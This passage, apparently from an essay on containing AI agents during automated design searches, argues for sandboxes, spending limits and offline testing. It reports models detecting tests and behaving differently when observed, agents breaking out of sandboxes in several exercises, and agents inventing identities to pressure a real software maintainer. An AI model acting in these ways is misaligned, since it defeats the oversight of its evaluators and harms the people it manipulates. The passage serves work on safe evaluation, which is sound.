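Some researchers would object that these measures are expensive and may produce misleading evidence. An agent that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, and a test without internet access can't show how an agent would misuse the internet.

These controls take time and effort. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new requirements slow its model releases. But the burden is modest for many searches, and the university's plan needs little more than a container, a spending limit and an afternoon's work.

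The concern about realism has some support. In Siren, Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility of a test in 67% of scenarios. Clubic reports a range of 43 to 67% for the four recent models, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that behaved better were also more suspicious, but the researchers don't know whether the suspicion caused the good behaviour or both came from training.

It isn't clear in which direction a test distorts the results. In *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly says that other experiments at Anthropic had the opposite result, and Claude sometimes respected limits better when it believed the situation was real. The break-ins during Anthropic's own exercises partly fit this, since the prompt had told the models they were in a simulation. An obviously artificial sandbox may therefore make a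 candidate look worse than it is.

Researchers can still observe much of what a contained agent tries to do. A blocked connection does no harm, and the host still records the attempt. Siren gave agents weak boundaries and an imitation internet inside a secure outer sandbox, so researchers could watch complete escapes without giving the agents live internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out.

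Some behaviour is difficult to reproduce this way. AISI's agents invented identities to put pressure on a real software maintainer, and a simulated maintainer might have responded differently. Someone eventually has to test agents with real people and services, but a design search is a poor place to do it because most candidates are untested and will be discarded. The operator can test one finalist after the search ends, with close supervision and the consent of the people it will deal with.
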